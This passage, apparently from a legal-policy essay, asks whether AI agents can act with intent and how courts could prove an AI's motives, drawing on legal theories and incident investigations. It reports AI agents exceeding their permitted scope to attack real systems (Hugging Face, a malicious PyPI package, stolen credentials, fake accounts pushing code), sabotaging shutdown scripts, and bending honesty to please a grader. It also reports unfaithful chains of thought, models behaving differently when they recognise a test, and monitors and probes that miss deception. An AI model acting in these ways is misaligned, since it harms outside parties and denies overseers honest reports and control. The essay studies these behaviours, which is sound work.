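Singapore's Court of Appeal faced a related problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). After a fault at a cryptocurrency exchange, a trading program made sales at about 250 times the going rate. The exchange canceled them and argued that the program's owner had known the buyers were making a mistake. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, explains that the court looked at what the programmer had known and intended because the programs were deterministic, meaning the same input always produced the same output.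 That reasoning fits software whose behavior somebody wrote, but it fits much less well when a model has learned a strategy that no programmer thought of, which is the situation Gervais and Nay have in mind.

### Gervais and Nay's five factors

Instead of a definition, Gervais and Nay give courts five factors to weigh:

- Autonomy and initiative, meaning how far the system chose its own methods without a human approving each step. An instruction such as "negotiate the best available terms" leaves a lot of room.
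- Goal persistence, meaning whether the system adapted to obstacles and kept working toward the same end.
- Inducement of reliance, as when a company designs a chatbot to seem caring or authoritative so that people will trust it.
- Opacity, meaning that nobody, including the developer, can reconstruct why the system acted as it did.
- Deployment context. Courts should be readier to find intent in fields such as finance and health care, or where children use the system.

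Only autonomy and persistence are evidence that a system did something on purpose. The other three factors are reasons for making a company pay. One of them, opacity, makes it harder to say that a system acted on purpose, because nobody can work out why it acted.

Gervais and Nay would answer that the factors are meant to justify attributing conduct to a company, not to establish a fact about a mind. But the result is awkward, because a court might find that an agent acted intentionally when it deleted a hospital's files and unintentionally when it deleted a bakery's. Lawyers could get used to this use of "intentional", but jurors would probably take the word in its ordinary sense. The factors also have no fixed weights, so a company would find it hard to predict the outcome.

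### Two experiments on persistence and strategy

Gervais and Nay also report two experiments on whether AI agents show the kinds of behavior from which courts infer intent in people. In the first, an agent had to build a small web server with a login system. It faced up to four kinds of obstacle: missing software, files it lacked permission to use, a network port already in use by another program, and settings that became corrupted halfway through. The order and severity of these failures varied at random across 50 trials.

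The agent rarely just repeated a failed command. It usually tried something else, and sometimes switched to another programming language or wrote its own cryptographic code. It completed the task most often when all four obstacles were present, apparently because small workarounds were useless and it had to start again with a new approach. It gave up in some of the 50 trials but never switched to a different goal.

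The second experiment had two agents negotiate a software license 100 times. One had instructions to keep the cost down, stay flexible and get access to the source code, and the other had instructions to maximize revenue and protect its intellectual property. Neither had a template or a list of tactics. They reached agreement every time, usually in fewer than half the permitted rounds, and invented terms not in their instructions. They also made things up, such as budget limits.

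Gervais and Nay acknowledge that their controlled tests covered only a few abilities and do not represent all AI systems. The sample was also small. With zero changes of goal in 50 trials, the true rate could still be almost 6% at the usual 95% confidence level. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, designed and ran the experiments and made the preliminary evaluation with little human steering. Gervais and Nay count this as further evidence of autonomy, but it is also a good reason for someone else to repeat the work.

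The results support the second part of an own-intent claim, that an AI can choose an act as a means to an end. They do not support the third part, because every goal came from an instruction, and an agent that never drifts from its instructions is in one sense the opposite of an agent with its own aims. The false budget limits come closer to supporting it, since nobody asked for them, but human negotiators often bluff about budgets, and the agents may have learned to do so from how people bargain.

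The experiments may be more useful as evidence about people. Gervais and Nay argue that as such findings accumulate, companies will find it harder to say they did not know an agent might keep going when it met an obstacle. A company that refused to run such tests before using an agent in a risky field might even be willfully blind.

### Using the AI's goal as evidence about people

Mukherjee and Chang think that an AI cannot have a guilty mind, but that a court should use its "operational agency" as evidence when judging the people who built or used it. Operational agency means the observable ways in which the AI pursues goals, predicts results and avoids harm. They call this approach a permeable legal fiction because the court looks through the AI to the people behind it.

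On this view, an AI's goal-directedness substitutes for intent. The evidence would include its reward function, which scores its behavior in training, and the examples its developers used to adjust it. Rewarding the AI for getting around copyright protection would be direct evidence that the developers intended infringement. If they had told it to maximize user engagement regardless of the consequences and it produced harmful content, that would suggest recklessness or negligence.

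The system's ability to predict results serves as a proxy for foresight, so a developer could hardly call a danger unforeseeable if the system had flagged it in its logs. The system's safeguards and the testing behind them show how much care the developer took.

Mukherjee and Chang give the example of a user who asks an agent for a report on market trends. The agent creates many other agents, which copy copyrighted material on a huge scale. The user's request was innocent, and none of the agents can be a defendant. Mukherjee and Chang would have the court draw a graph with the people, companies and AI systems as points and their instructions and actions as the lines between them. The court would then use the three kinds of evidence to decide how much each person or company contributed to the harm.

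The proposal is practical because a claimant can ask for reward functions, logs and safety tests. It works best when an AI pursued the goal its developers gave it, but an own-intent claim is about a goal that nobody gave it. For example, OpenAI's training rewarded an agent that took control of a computer to change the time on a social media post, and there is no evidence that anyone at OpenAI wanted agents to do such things. In that case, the reward is evidence of a badly designed test, and perhaps of negligence, but poor evidence of what OpenAI intended.

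### Ashton's definitions of direct and oblique intent

Some wrongs cannot be identified without knowing the actor's aim. US law bans spoofing, which is placing an order on a financial market with the intent to cancel it before anyone accepts it. Honest traders also cancel orders, so a high cancellation rate proves little. If a bank's trading program learned on its own to place and cancel orders, a regulator would need to know what it means for a program to intend a cancellation.

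Ashton draws on criminal law for an answer. An agent directly intends a result if it meets four conditions:

1. It could have acted differently.
2. It could observe or infer the result.
3. It could foresee that its action might cause the result.
4. It aimed at the result.

An agent can intend a result that is unlikely. An assassin who fires from so far away that the shot will probably miss still intends to hit. An agent also intends whatever it must bring about as a means to its goal.

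The fourth condition is the difficult one. Ashton allows a court to find an aim if the agent either wanted the result or had alternatives that it expected to be less likely to cause it. The second route is much too broad. A man who burns leaves near his neighbor's shed knows that composting them would be less likely to set the shed on fire. He would therefore have intended the fire even if he hoped to avoid it, and the difference between purpose and recklessness would nearly disappear. A later version of the definition omits this route and includes a suggested test of whether the agent would have chosen another action if this one could not have produced the result.

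An agent obliquely intends a side effect if the effect is almost certain to follow from its action, or to follow if its plan succeeds. In Ashton's example, someone plants an unreliable bomb on a plane to collect the insurance. If the bomb has a 10% chance of going off, the passengers' deaths are unlikely when the bomber plants it, but they are almost certain if the plan works, so the bomber obliquely intends them. The Model Penal Code's definition of knowledge is narrower, because it requires practical certainty that the conduct will cause the result.

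Oblique intent may be easier to prove for AI than direct intent, because a court would not need to identify the agent's exact goal. Suppose an agent deletes a folder to free up space and is almost certain that the folder holds a customer's only backups. The agent obliquely intends the loss of the backups, whatever it wanted the space for.

### Ward and colleagues' causal test

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intent through the agent's reasons. An agent intends to cause an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for it had that action also been certain to cause the outcome. For example, a person who waters plants to make them grow would not bother if the plants were going to grow anyway.

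The test can be written as an inequality. Let V(a) be the value the agent expects from the action it took, and let V(a′ | o) be the value it would expect from another action, a′, if the outcome o were certain to happen anyway. The agent intends o if there is an alternative for which

V(a′ | o) ≥ V(a).

Suppose a man burns down a shed to clear his view. The view is worth 10 to him, and the trouble and risk of starting a fire reduce that by 2, so V(a) is 8. Doing nothing is normally worth 0. If the shed were about to collapse and clear the view anyway, doing nothing would be worth 10. That is more than 8, so he intends to clear the view. He also intends to destroy the shed, as a means. Suppose there is also a bicycle in the shed that he doesn't care about. If the bicycle were going to be destroyed anyway, doing nothing would still be worth 0, which is less than 8, so he does not intend to destroy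 it. Ashton would add that the man obliquely intends its destruction if he knows it is there.

People often act for several reasons, none of which would be enough alone. Ward and colleagues therefore look for the smallest set of outcomes that would together have made the alternative as good. Requiring the smallest set excludes side effects.

Outsiders rarely know what an agent values, so Ward and colleagues also define intent by behavior. The experimenter makes an outcome certain, and if the agent then changes what it does, it counts as having intended that outcome. They prove that the two definitions agree if the agent always makes the best choice, even when its surroundings change, and changes its behavior only when it gains by doing so. Real AI systems meet these conditions only approximately.

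They apply this version to an agent that learned to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to collect a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When experimenters put the coin directly in front of the agent, it still ran to the right-hand end. Getting the coin was therefore not enough to explain its behavior, although its developers had rewarded it for that. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, changed course to collect the coin, so it did intend to get it.

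The first agent is a problem for Mukherjee and Chang, because a court that read its reward function would have misidentified its goal. It is also a small example of misalignment that can be described without a theory of consciousness.

The behavioral test can mislead when the experimenter changes more than the outcome. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When they added that the user already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 intended to teach the user to make explosives. But GPT-4 may not have recognized what the instructions were for until the user mentioned C-4, or the mention may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm.

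### What the Hugging Face agents intended

The same test can be applied to the July break-in by imagining that an agent was certain to get something without attacking Hugging Face.

| What the agent gets anyway | Would it still attack? | What this implies |
|---|---|---|
| The correct flag | Many agents did | The flag alone was not their reason |
| A pass from the scorer | Probably not | They intended to pass the test |
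| Hugging Face's records on scoring and solutions | Probably not | They intended to get the records, as a means |
| Disruption at Hugging Face | Probably | The disruption was a side effect |

Only the first row is based on what agents did. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had a universal way to cheat on ExploitGym within four hours, and then spent days trying to make the scorer accept it. The other rows are predictions from the agents' chains of thought. Nobody could test these predictions on the main model, because OpenAI had encrypted it. The predictions also describe the group better than they describe any one agent.

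The agents presumably had no reason to prefer unauthorized access to permitted access, but that would not be a defense if they were people. Under the Model Penal Code, acting purposely requires only awareness of a circumstance such as the lack of permission, and many agents wrote that Hugging Face was out of bounds. A few agents refused to take part, which shows that the others could also have done otherwise.

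All of this concerns how the agents tried to pass, not why they tried so hard. The immediate reason is that OpenAI had given them the test. Ward and colleagues found something similar when they told GPT-4 to make a user say "banana" and added that the user would say "monkey" first. GPT-4 steered the conversation toward "monkey" and then toward "banana". By their test for intention, it intended both, although the instruction asked only for "banana" and "monkey" was a step toward it.

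OpenAI's instructions did not supply the willingness to use forbidden means. To find out where that willingness came from, researchers would have to vary the instructions and the training instead of the outcome. The causal test can therefore support the second part of an own-intent claim, but the third requires a different experiment.

### Putting the AI on trial

Gabriel Hallevy, an Israeli professor of criminal law, described three models of criminal liability for AI in a 2010 article. In the first, the AI is an innocent agent, and the person who used it to commit a crime is guilty. In the second, a programmer or user is liable for a crime they did not plan but should have foreseen as a natural and probable consequence of the AI's actions. In the third, the AI itself is guilty because it performed the act and had the required knowledge or intent.

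The first model is close to existing law. The second would stretch it, since a programmer who failed to foresee a crime would normally be negligent at most. For the third, more radical model, Hallevy argued that the law already convicts companies, which have no bodies or souls, and that courts could adapt their sentences to AI. Deleting the software would correspond to the death penalty, and switching it off for a fixed period would correspond to imprisonment.

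The law professors Ryan Abbott and Alex Sarch examined the idea more skeptically in a 2019 article on punishing AI. They focused mainly on what they call hard AI crimes, where an AI does something that would be criminal for a person and no human is criminally responsible. One objection to punishing AI, the "eligibility challenge", is that an AI is not the kind of thing that can deserve punishment.

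Abbott and Sarch thought this could be answered, at least in principle. As Ashton summarizes their argument, a person is criminally culpable for showing too little regard for interests that the law protects. An AI that has goals, gathers information, forms strategies and knows its legal duties might show the same disregard if it breached those duties anyway. The Hugging Face agent comes fairly close to this description, since it wrote that the user had authorized only the target server and then attacked regardless.

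Even so, Abbott and Sarch do not recommend punishing AI. They think convicting machines would require large changes to the law for uncertain benefits, and prefer more modest changes to the criminal and civil liability of the people behind the machines. Gervais and Nay also reject Hallevy's third model. In their view, an AI's purposeful behavior can matter in law without making the AI eligible for blame.

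### State laws against AI personhood

An AI would have to be a legal person before anyone could prosecute it. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the most sophisticated robots might one day become "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause, but the European Commission did not take up the idea. Some scholars still favor a limited form of personhood, such as an AI company that must carry insurance for its victims. Critics quoted by Mukherjee and Chang warn of a "legal black hole" that would absorb human responsibility and could not be punished.

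Tennessee has become the fourth American state to ban AI personhood, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood*. AI Law Wiki's *News State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026) reports that the state's Senate passed the bill 26 to 6 and its House passed it 93 to 2. Oklahoma's House voted 94 to 2 for a similar bill in March, according to The Regulatory Review.

Some newer bills address sentience as well as legal status. The Missouri House of Representatives' *AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act* would declare AI systems non-sentient for all purposes under state law and deny that they have consciousness or self-awareness. AI Frontiers reports that bills of this kind also bar AI from marrying, owning property, holding corporate office or bearing responsibility for harm.

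These laws block Hallevy's third model, but they should not stop a court from attributing an AI's conduct to a company. A company might argue that something without self-awareness cannot intend anything, so there is nothing to attribute. Gervais and Nay have a good answer, because their theory does not depend on consciousness, and neither does Ward and colleagues' test. To prevent this argument, a legislature could state that a ban on personhood does not affect how courts judge an AI's behavior.

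### Whether a thermostat would qualify

A thermostat passes a crude version of the causal test. It would leave the heating off if the room were going to be warm anyway, so by that test it intends to warm the room. Ward and colleagues concede that their behavioral definition may cover "a very broad range of systems". If almost any machine with a target can have intent, a finding of intent provides little information about a system.

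They reply that the definition suits a system better the more it behaves like a rational agent when its surroundings change. A thermostat does badly on this measure because it will let the room go cold if someone holds a lit match under its sensor. Ashton requires an agent to be able to predict the results of its actions with its own model of the world, which would also exclude a thermostat.

Some programs that fall between thermostats and language models are hard to classify. Mukherjee and Chang cite experiments in which pricing programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating. Some such programs learn which actions are profitable without explicitly predicting what will happen. Under Ashton's conditions, whether such a program intended the high prices could depend on how it was programmed, even though customers would pay the same either way.

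The agents that attacked Hugging Face are well outside this gray area, since they wrote out plans, discussed what they expected to happen and considered alternatives. The broad definitions are therefore a bigger problem for a general rule than for this case. A court could address the problem by requiring evidence of planning before treating any software's conduct as intentional.

### Whether imputed intent would protect companies

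A finding that an AI acted intentionally could help companies shift liability onto their software, a milder form of the problem that lawmakers see in AI personhood. Courts sometimes relieve a careless defendant of liability because someone else's deliberate act came between the carelessness and the harm. A developer could argue that its AI's decision to break in was such an act.

The rules about employees create a similar problem for claimants. An employer is generally not liable for what an employee does purely for personal reasons. If a claimant proved that an AI was pursuing a goal of its own, the company could argue that the AI was no longer acting on the company's behalf. Stronger evidence for the third part of an own-intent claim would also strengthen this defense.

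Gervais and Nay reply that under their theory, people and companies always remain responsible. They cite *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), in which a federal appeals court treated the recommendations of TikTok's algorithm as TikTok's own expressive conduct. California's AB 316 also impedes any argument by a company that the AI is responsible instead. Someone else's deliberate act does not normally excuse a defendant who had a duty to guard against it, and a company's duty to contain a hacking agent would be such a duty.

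These replies are good enough for the Hugging Face case, because the agents were trying to pass OpenAI's own test. They are weaker for a future agent that worked against its developer, such as one that copied itself to another company's servers to avoid being shut down. If courts adopt the theory, they should make clear that an AI's purposes can increase a company's liability but never reduce it.

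Insurance is a more practical worry because liability policies commonly exclude harm that the policyholder intended. If a court attributed an AI's intent to a small company, the insurer might refuse to pay, and the victim could recover less than through an ordinary negligence claim.

### Whether there is anything to punish

The traditional view holds that neither condemnation nor warning affects a program, which is a direct argument against convicting one. In practice, it is also unclear which copy of a model a court should sentence, since a company can run thousands of them, and Gervais and Nay note that an AI can change into "different" persons. The developer or deployer would pay any fine.

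Supporters of punishing AI can reply that a conviction might still express public condemnation, give victims some satisfaction, and deter developers, who would not want to lose a model that was expensive to train. But a court or regulator could order a company to stop using a dangerous model without convicting the model. Developers can also retrain a model to change its behavior without any finding of guilt. Companies are different because a fine on a company affects people who can change what it does.

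Gervais and Nay largely accept this objection. They would keep criminal law as a backstop and aim it at people who recklessly deploy dangerous systems. A prosecutor in the case of the hospital whose AI agent submitted false bills would therefore still need to prove that a human had a guilty mind. A civil claimant might be able to rely on the agent's own purpose, if there was good enough evidence of it.

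## How well an AI's motives can be established

A claimant who wants to rely on an AI agent's own purpose can use five main kinds of evidence: records of its actions, its chain of thought, its answers to later questions, reruns with one condition changed, and measurements of activity inside the model. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used all five to investigate incidents in which Claude broke into real organizations' systems during hacking tests.

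The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5. Its task was to hack a fictional company, and its instructions stated that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and one leaked login credentials that Mythos 5 used to get into a real security vendor's database. In its chain of thought, the model repeatedly called its surroundings a simulation.

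On July 30, 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the exercise. If so, the break-ins were closer to mistakes than to choices. Anthropic later withdrew this explanation, concluding that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed when its only evidence was what Claude had written.

### Records of what an agent did

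Action records are the best evidence of whether anyone instructed the harmful act, because they normally include the instructions the agent received as well as the commands it ran. They can also help show that the agent chose the act. Mythos 5 took about 1,300 actions between settling on its plan and publishing the package. It tried one email provider after another, searched for a phone number it could register with, and looked for cryptocurrency to pay for one, none of which happens by accident. But the same commands would have made sense if Mythos 5 had sincerely believed that PyPI was a replica, so the record cannot establish whether it knew that real systems were at risk.

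Records can be false, as some of the Hugging Face agents' transcripts were, and investigators can overlook the ones that matter. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set in which Claude also had internet access, and that set included a fourth break-in. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, using an automated first stage to pick out 9.2 million for Claude to review. The second search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

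The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has a similar problem when it looks for cheating. It revised its automated monitor several times to reduce false alarms and tested it on known examples of cheating to estimate how much cheating the monitor missed. The institute still treats its counts of cheating as lower bounds.

Even an accurate count of actions can give the wrong impression of how often a model misbehaves. In hacking tests in July 2026, UK AISI identified 19 actions that went beyond what the tests allowed, 17 of them by Mythos 5. Most came from a single agent's sustained effort. The number of runs in which a model went out of bounds is more informative about its general tendency. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%. With so few runs,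 the true rate for that test could plausibly be between about 11% and 35%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol went out of bounds in one of its 35 runs.

### What an agent writes before it acts

A chain of thought is most useful for showing whether an agent chose an act as a means to an end, but it can mislead by leaving out the real reason. In a 2025 study, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints about the answer to test questions. When a model had evidently used the hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39%. Both models are now old and the test was narrow, but the result is a reason not to treat a motive as absent just because the model never wrote it down.

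A chain of thought can also contain a bad justification that the model seems to accept. Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could tell real systems from simulated ones by showing each command result from the incident to a separate copy of the model, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 clearly said that the system was real after only 1% of its actions. It treated 72% of the results as part of the simulation and ignored the question for the rest.

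Mythos 5 was therefore able to recognize the evidence but mostly didn't once it was focused on the task. Anthropic found no sign that the model was knowingly lying. Biased reasoning of this kind complicates an own-intent claim because it falls between an innocent mistake and a fully informed choice. New monitors that Anthropic tested, which read chains of thought, would also have missed this incident because they accepted Mythos 5's reasoning that nothing real was at stake.

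A model's visible reasoning is becoming weaker evidence of its motives. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that the most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to.

### What a model says when questioned later

Investigators can stop a transcript at any point, insert a question and see how the model answers. Anthropic did this at many points in the Mythos 5 transcript, asking whether the model's actions might affect real systems. Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to the malicious package, about 88% of its answers acknowledged this possibility. The share fell to about 15% within 200 actions and was close to zero by the time the model published the package. This suggests that Mythos 5 went ahead with some awareness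 of the danger and later lost that awareness.

The answers changed with the wording of the question, however. When Anthropic described the reply as a private note that the operators would not read, the share of answers admitting possible harm rose from 13% to 27%. When the model admitted possible harm, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases, the model took back the admission and insisted that everything was simulated. It stopped or scaled back its actions in only 7%.

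At least some of these contradictory answers must have been wrong, and there is no general error rate for such answers because investigators rarely have an independent way to check them. Anthropic says it still trusts chains of thought and follow-up answers more than its other methods because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. That is a sensible reason to start with them, but Anthropic's retraction shows that a familiar method can badly mislead investigators.

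### Reruns with one condition changed

Investigators can test an explanation of a model's behavior with reruns instead of relying only on the model's own account. Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from the point where it was about to commit to its plan, added signs that the internet was real, and let it continue. The share of reruns in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went on to act outside the test environment stayed at around 45%.

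If the model had attacked because it believed it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have made the attack less common. Anthropic then added a line saying outright that the host was live on the public internet. In these reruns the model never continued with its original plan, although in 22% of them it looked for a simulated way to upload the package. So Mythos 5 held back when harm to real systems was certain but not when it was only likely, which looks more like recklessness than a wish to do damage.

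The other incidents had different explanations, though the harm was similar. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company and assumed that it was allowed to attack. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized an attack, the model attacked much less often. An internal research model stopped its attack as soon as it realized that its target was real, but in most reruns it kept going. A court that saw only the original transcript would have formed too favorable an impression of that model.

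Reruns can also reveal a more ordinary cause for behavior that looks self-interested. In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risks, gave models a series of math problems and warned them partway through that a script would soon shut them down. OpenAI's o3 sometimes sabotaged the script, which some people took for a self-preservation instinct. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda at Google DeepMind suspected that the models were just trying to finish the problems, as instructed. They repeated the test with instructions stating that shutdown took priority over the remaining problems, and o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped sabotaging the script entirely.

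Palisade tested more models later that year, and some still sabotaged the shutdown despite an explicit instruction not to interfere, in one case 97% of the time. An ambiguous instruction was a good explanation for the behavior of some models but not all.

The placement of an instruction can also affect whether a model follows it. Anthropic inserted a reminder into the Mythos 5 transcript that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped immediately 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it read, but stopped only 40% of the time when the reminder came three steps earlier. Anthropic suspects that the model had built up a kind of momentum. A defendant could fairly cite the 90% figure as evidence that the model respected limits, and a claimant could as fairly cite the 40% figure against that view.

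The main weakness of reruns is that they are artificial. An edited transcript may still contain the model's earlier misbehavior, and the model may continue it. The model may also realize that it is being tested. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. But the newer models did so only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated.

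UK AISI's July tests have led to a similar dispute. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 used fake accounts in those tests to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better in later testing, but Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether they did so because of improved training or because they recognized that they were being evaluated.

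### An experiment on pleasing the grader

The hardest part of an own-intent claim is showing that the AI's goal was a lasting disposition that came from training. During training, an automated grader scores much of what a model does. A model that has learned to seek high scores from its grader will behave exactly like one that aims to serve its users, as long as the grader rewards what the users want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to distinguish these two motives in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*.

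The researchers wrote thousands of fictional documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers, and trained two copies of the same model on them. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task no matter what while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The documents described only what the grader and the leadership wanted, never how AI models behaved, so the copies had no example to imitate. The researchers avoided stating these preferences in the prompt because a model might not believe them or might take them for a test.

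Both copies then did the same tasks. The measure of grader-pleasing is the difference

R(grader wants f, others want the opposite) − R(grader wants the opposite, others want f),

where R is how often the model does f. A model that ignores the grader's wishes and follows the other side's would get a negative score.

Højmark and colleagues tested an early and a late version of o3 from the same training run, with about 300 attempts for each figure. In one task, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest but could finish the job only by breaking that promise.

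| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The version from late in training was much more responsive to what it thought the grader wanted. Its honesty depended largely on whether it believed honesty earned a reward. Tests of coding style, such as the choice between single and double quotation marks, showed a similar trend. During training, the models increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. Their choices in conflicts that did not involve the grader changed comparatively little.

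To check their method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to three models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please. An earlier version of the method, which taught the models only one side's preference, had failed this check because the models assumed that the other sides would agree. The three successes are encouraging, but they come from models with unusually strong preferences and do not provide an error rate for ordinary models.

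The o3 versions had no safety training, and the results apply only to the kinds of tasks tested. They also do not show whether a model wants the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. Still, they are the best evidence so far that training can produce the kind of disposition an own-intent claim requires. The Hugging Face agents' preoccupation with their scorer is what one would expect from such a disposition, but a court would want the test repeated on the model that carried out the attack.

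The same experiments show why reading chains of thought is not enough. In tests designed to reveal this motive, the two versions of o3 wrote about graders in 30–32% of transcripts but took final actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%, so in at least some cases they acted on the motive without mentioning it.

### Measurements inside the model

As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can train a simple statistical detector, known as a probe, to recognize patterns in them. Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, built a probe in 2025 for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They trained it on examples of honest and deceptive answers, then tried it on more realistic cases, including one in which the model concealed insider trading.

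With its threshold set to wrongly flag 1% of ordinary conversations, the probe caught 95–99% of deceptive answers. At the lower figure, a flag is 95 times as likely for a deceptive answer as for an honest one, which statisticians call a likelihood ratio of 95.

How strongly a flag from the probe indicates deception depends on how common deception is. Suppose a model deceives in one of every 1,000 answers. Among 100,000 answers, the probe would catch at least 95 of the 100 deceptive ones but would also flag about 1,000 honest ones, so fewer than one flag in ten would be correct. If other evidence had already put the probability of deception at 50%, a flag would raise it to about 99%. A probe is therefore much better for confirming a well-founded suspicion than for screening answers when deception is rare.

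Both calculations assume that the 1% false-alarm rate holds for the transcript in question. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues measured that rate on conversations unrelated to deception, and a probe might raise far more false alarms on a long record of an agent discussing passwords and break-ins. They judged the probe promising but not good enough to be a robust defense. Even a perfect probe would show only that an answer was deceptive, not what goal the deception served or where that goal came from.

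Anthropic used two other tools on Mythos 5. One translates activations into paragraphs of ordinary language, but its output can include fabrications. The other measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually come before a given word. Together they provided what Anthropic calls weak evidence that some of the model's statements were more confident than its internal state, or inconsistent with it.

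Changing a model's activations can be more informative than reading them, because it is like rerunning a test with one condition inside the model changed. Højmark and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic found the internal pattern that Claude Fable 5 used to represent its grader and suppressed it during training tasks. The model's behavior changed and it earned lower scores, so the pattern must have helped produce the original behavior.

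### The comparison with talking apes

Some researchers think the whole field reads too much into what models do. In 2025 Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute compared research on AI scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, to attempts to teach language to apes in the 1960s and 1970s. The chimpanzee Washoe signed "water" and "bird" on seeing a swan. Her trainers thought she had invented a name for it, but she might have been signing about the water and then the bird. The psychologist Herbert Terrace at first believed that another chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, could form sentences, but when he studied the videotapes he found that Nim was mostly copying his teachers' recent signs.

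Summerfield and colleagues saw the same mistakes in work on scheming. Researchers relied on striking anecdotes, often without a control condition or a clear hypothesis, and described the results in words like "faking", which assume a motive. Many had put models in contrived situations that practically invited bad behavior. The shutdown experiments illustrate the danger, since clarifying a single instruction removed what had looked like a survival instinct in three models.

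Evidence published since then answers part of this criticism. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR's first survey of AI companies' internal agents, in May 2026, documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. METR (2026) rates incidents on one scale for how far an agent knowingly went beyond its permitted scope and on another for what it did to avoid detection. But a list of incidents is still anecdotal without a count of how often nothing went wrong. The institute's count of 10 runs out of 122 provides that comparison, and Højmark and colleagues' paired models are the kind of control that Summerfield and colleagues wanted.

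It is now hard to deny that AI agents sometimes knowingly exceed their permitted limits to complete a task. Sceptics still have good reason to doubt that they have hidden, lasting aims. Anthropic found no sign that Claude had goals beyond its assigned tasks in any of the four incidents. The explanation Anthropic retracted had mistakenly taken an innocent-sounding chain of thought at face value, which shows that reading too much into an AI's stated reasoning can also work in the AI's favor.

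### What METR's proposal would add

Outsiders usually see much less than the developer does. Writing for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (October 2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in Anthropic's models was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

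On July 28, 2026, METR proposed how independent researchers should investigate serious incidents. According to The Decoder, METR wants them to establish what an agent did and under what conditions, whether it tried to deceive people, and whether it would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR also wants them to find out how the behavior arose in training and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause.

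To investigate an AI's motives, METR wants researchers to have either complete transcripts or enough of the original setup to reconstruct what happened. It also wants them to be able to interview staff, run every model involved, and reproduce the behavior in similar situations. With such access to the main model in the Hugging Face case, investigators could have truthfully told agents that the scorer checked only the flag, then counted how many still attacked.

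Tracing a behavior to training is harder. METR suggests using AI classifiers to search training data for similar incidents, which could show whether a model had been rewarded for breaking rules before. A more thorough test would be an ablation, in which researchers remove part of the training data, retrain the model and see whether the behavior goes away. This would be strong evidence of where the behavior came from. But retraining a leading model is very expensive, so researchers would probably have to use smaller models or shorter training runs, and the resulting models might not behave the same way.

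Even full access to a model and its training data may not reveal why it reasons as it does. Anthropic searched its models and training data back to the Claude 4 series for the origin of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and found no single root cause. The reasoning appeared in training transcripts but did not become more common as training went on, which suggests that the training tasks were not directly rewarding it. Adding more tasks designed to teach good conduct reduced the biased reasoning.

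METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests narrower investigations to publish basic facts sooner. Anthropic has since signed an agreement for METR to investigate its four incidents over an initial eight weeks. The agreement lets METR see transcripts from outside the incident period and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information. These terms are much broader than those OpenAI gave the investigators of the Hugging Face break-in.

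## Whether a court would admit expert evidence about an AI's motives

A jury might never hear the findings of an investigation into an AI's motives, even if the investigators had full access to the model. American judges decide whether jurors may hear an expert's testimony, and research on AI motives is new enough that parts of it could fail the test for admissibility.

### The federal test

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs expert testimony in federal courts. The expert must be qualified, and the side offering the expert must show that the testimony will help the jury, that it rests on sufficient facts or data and reliable methods, and that the expert applied those methods reliably to the case.

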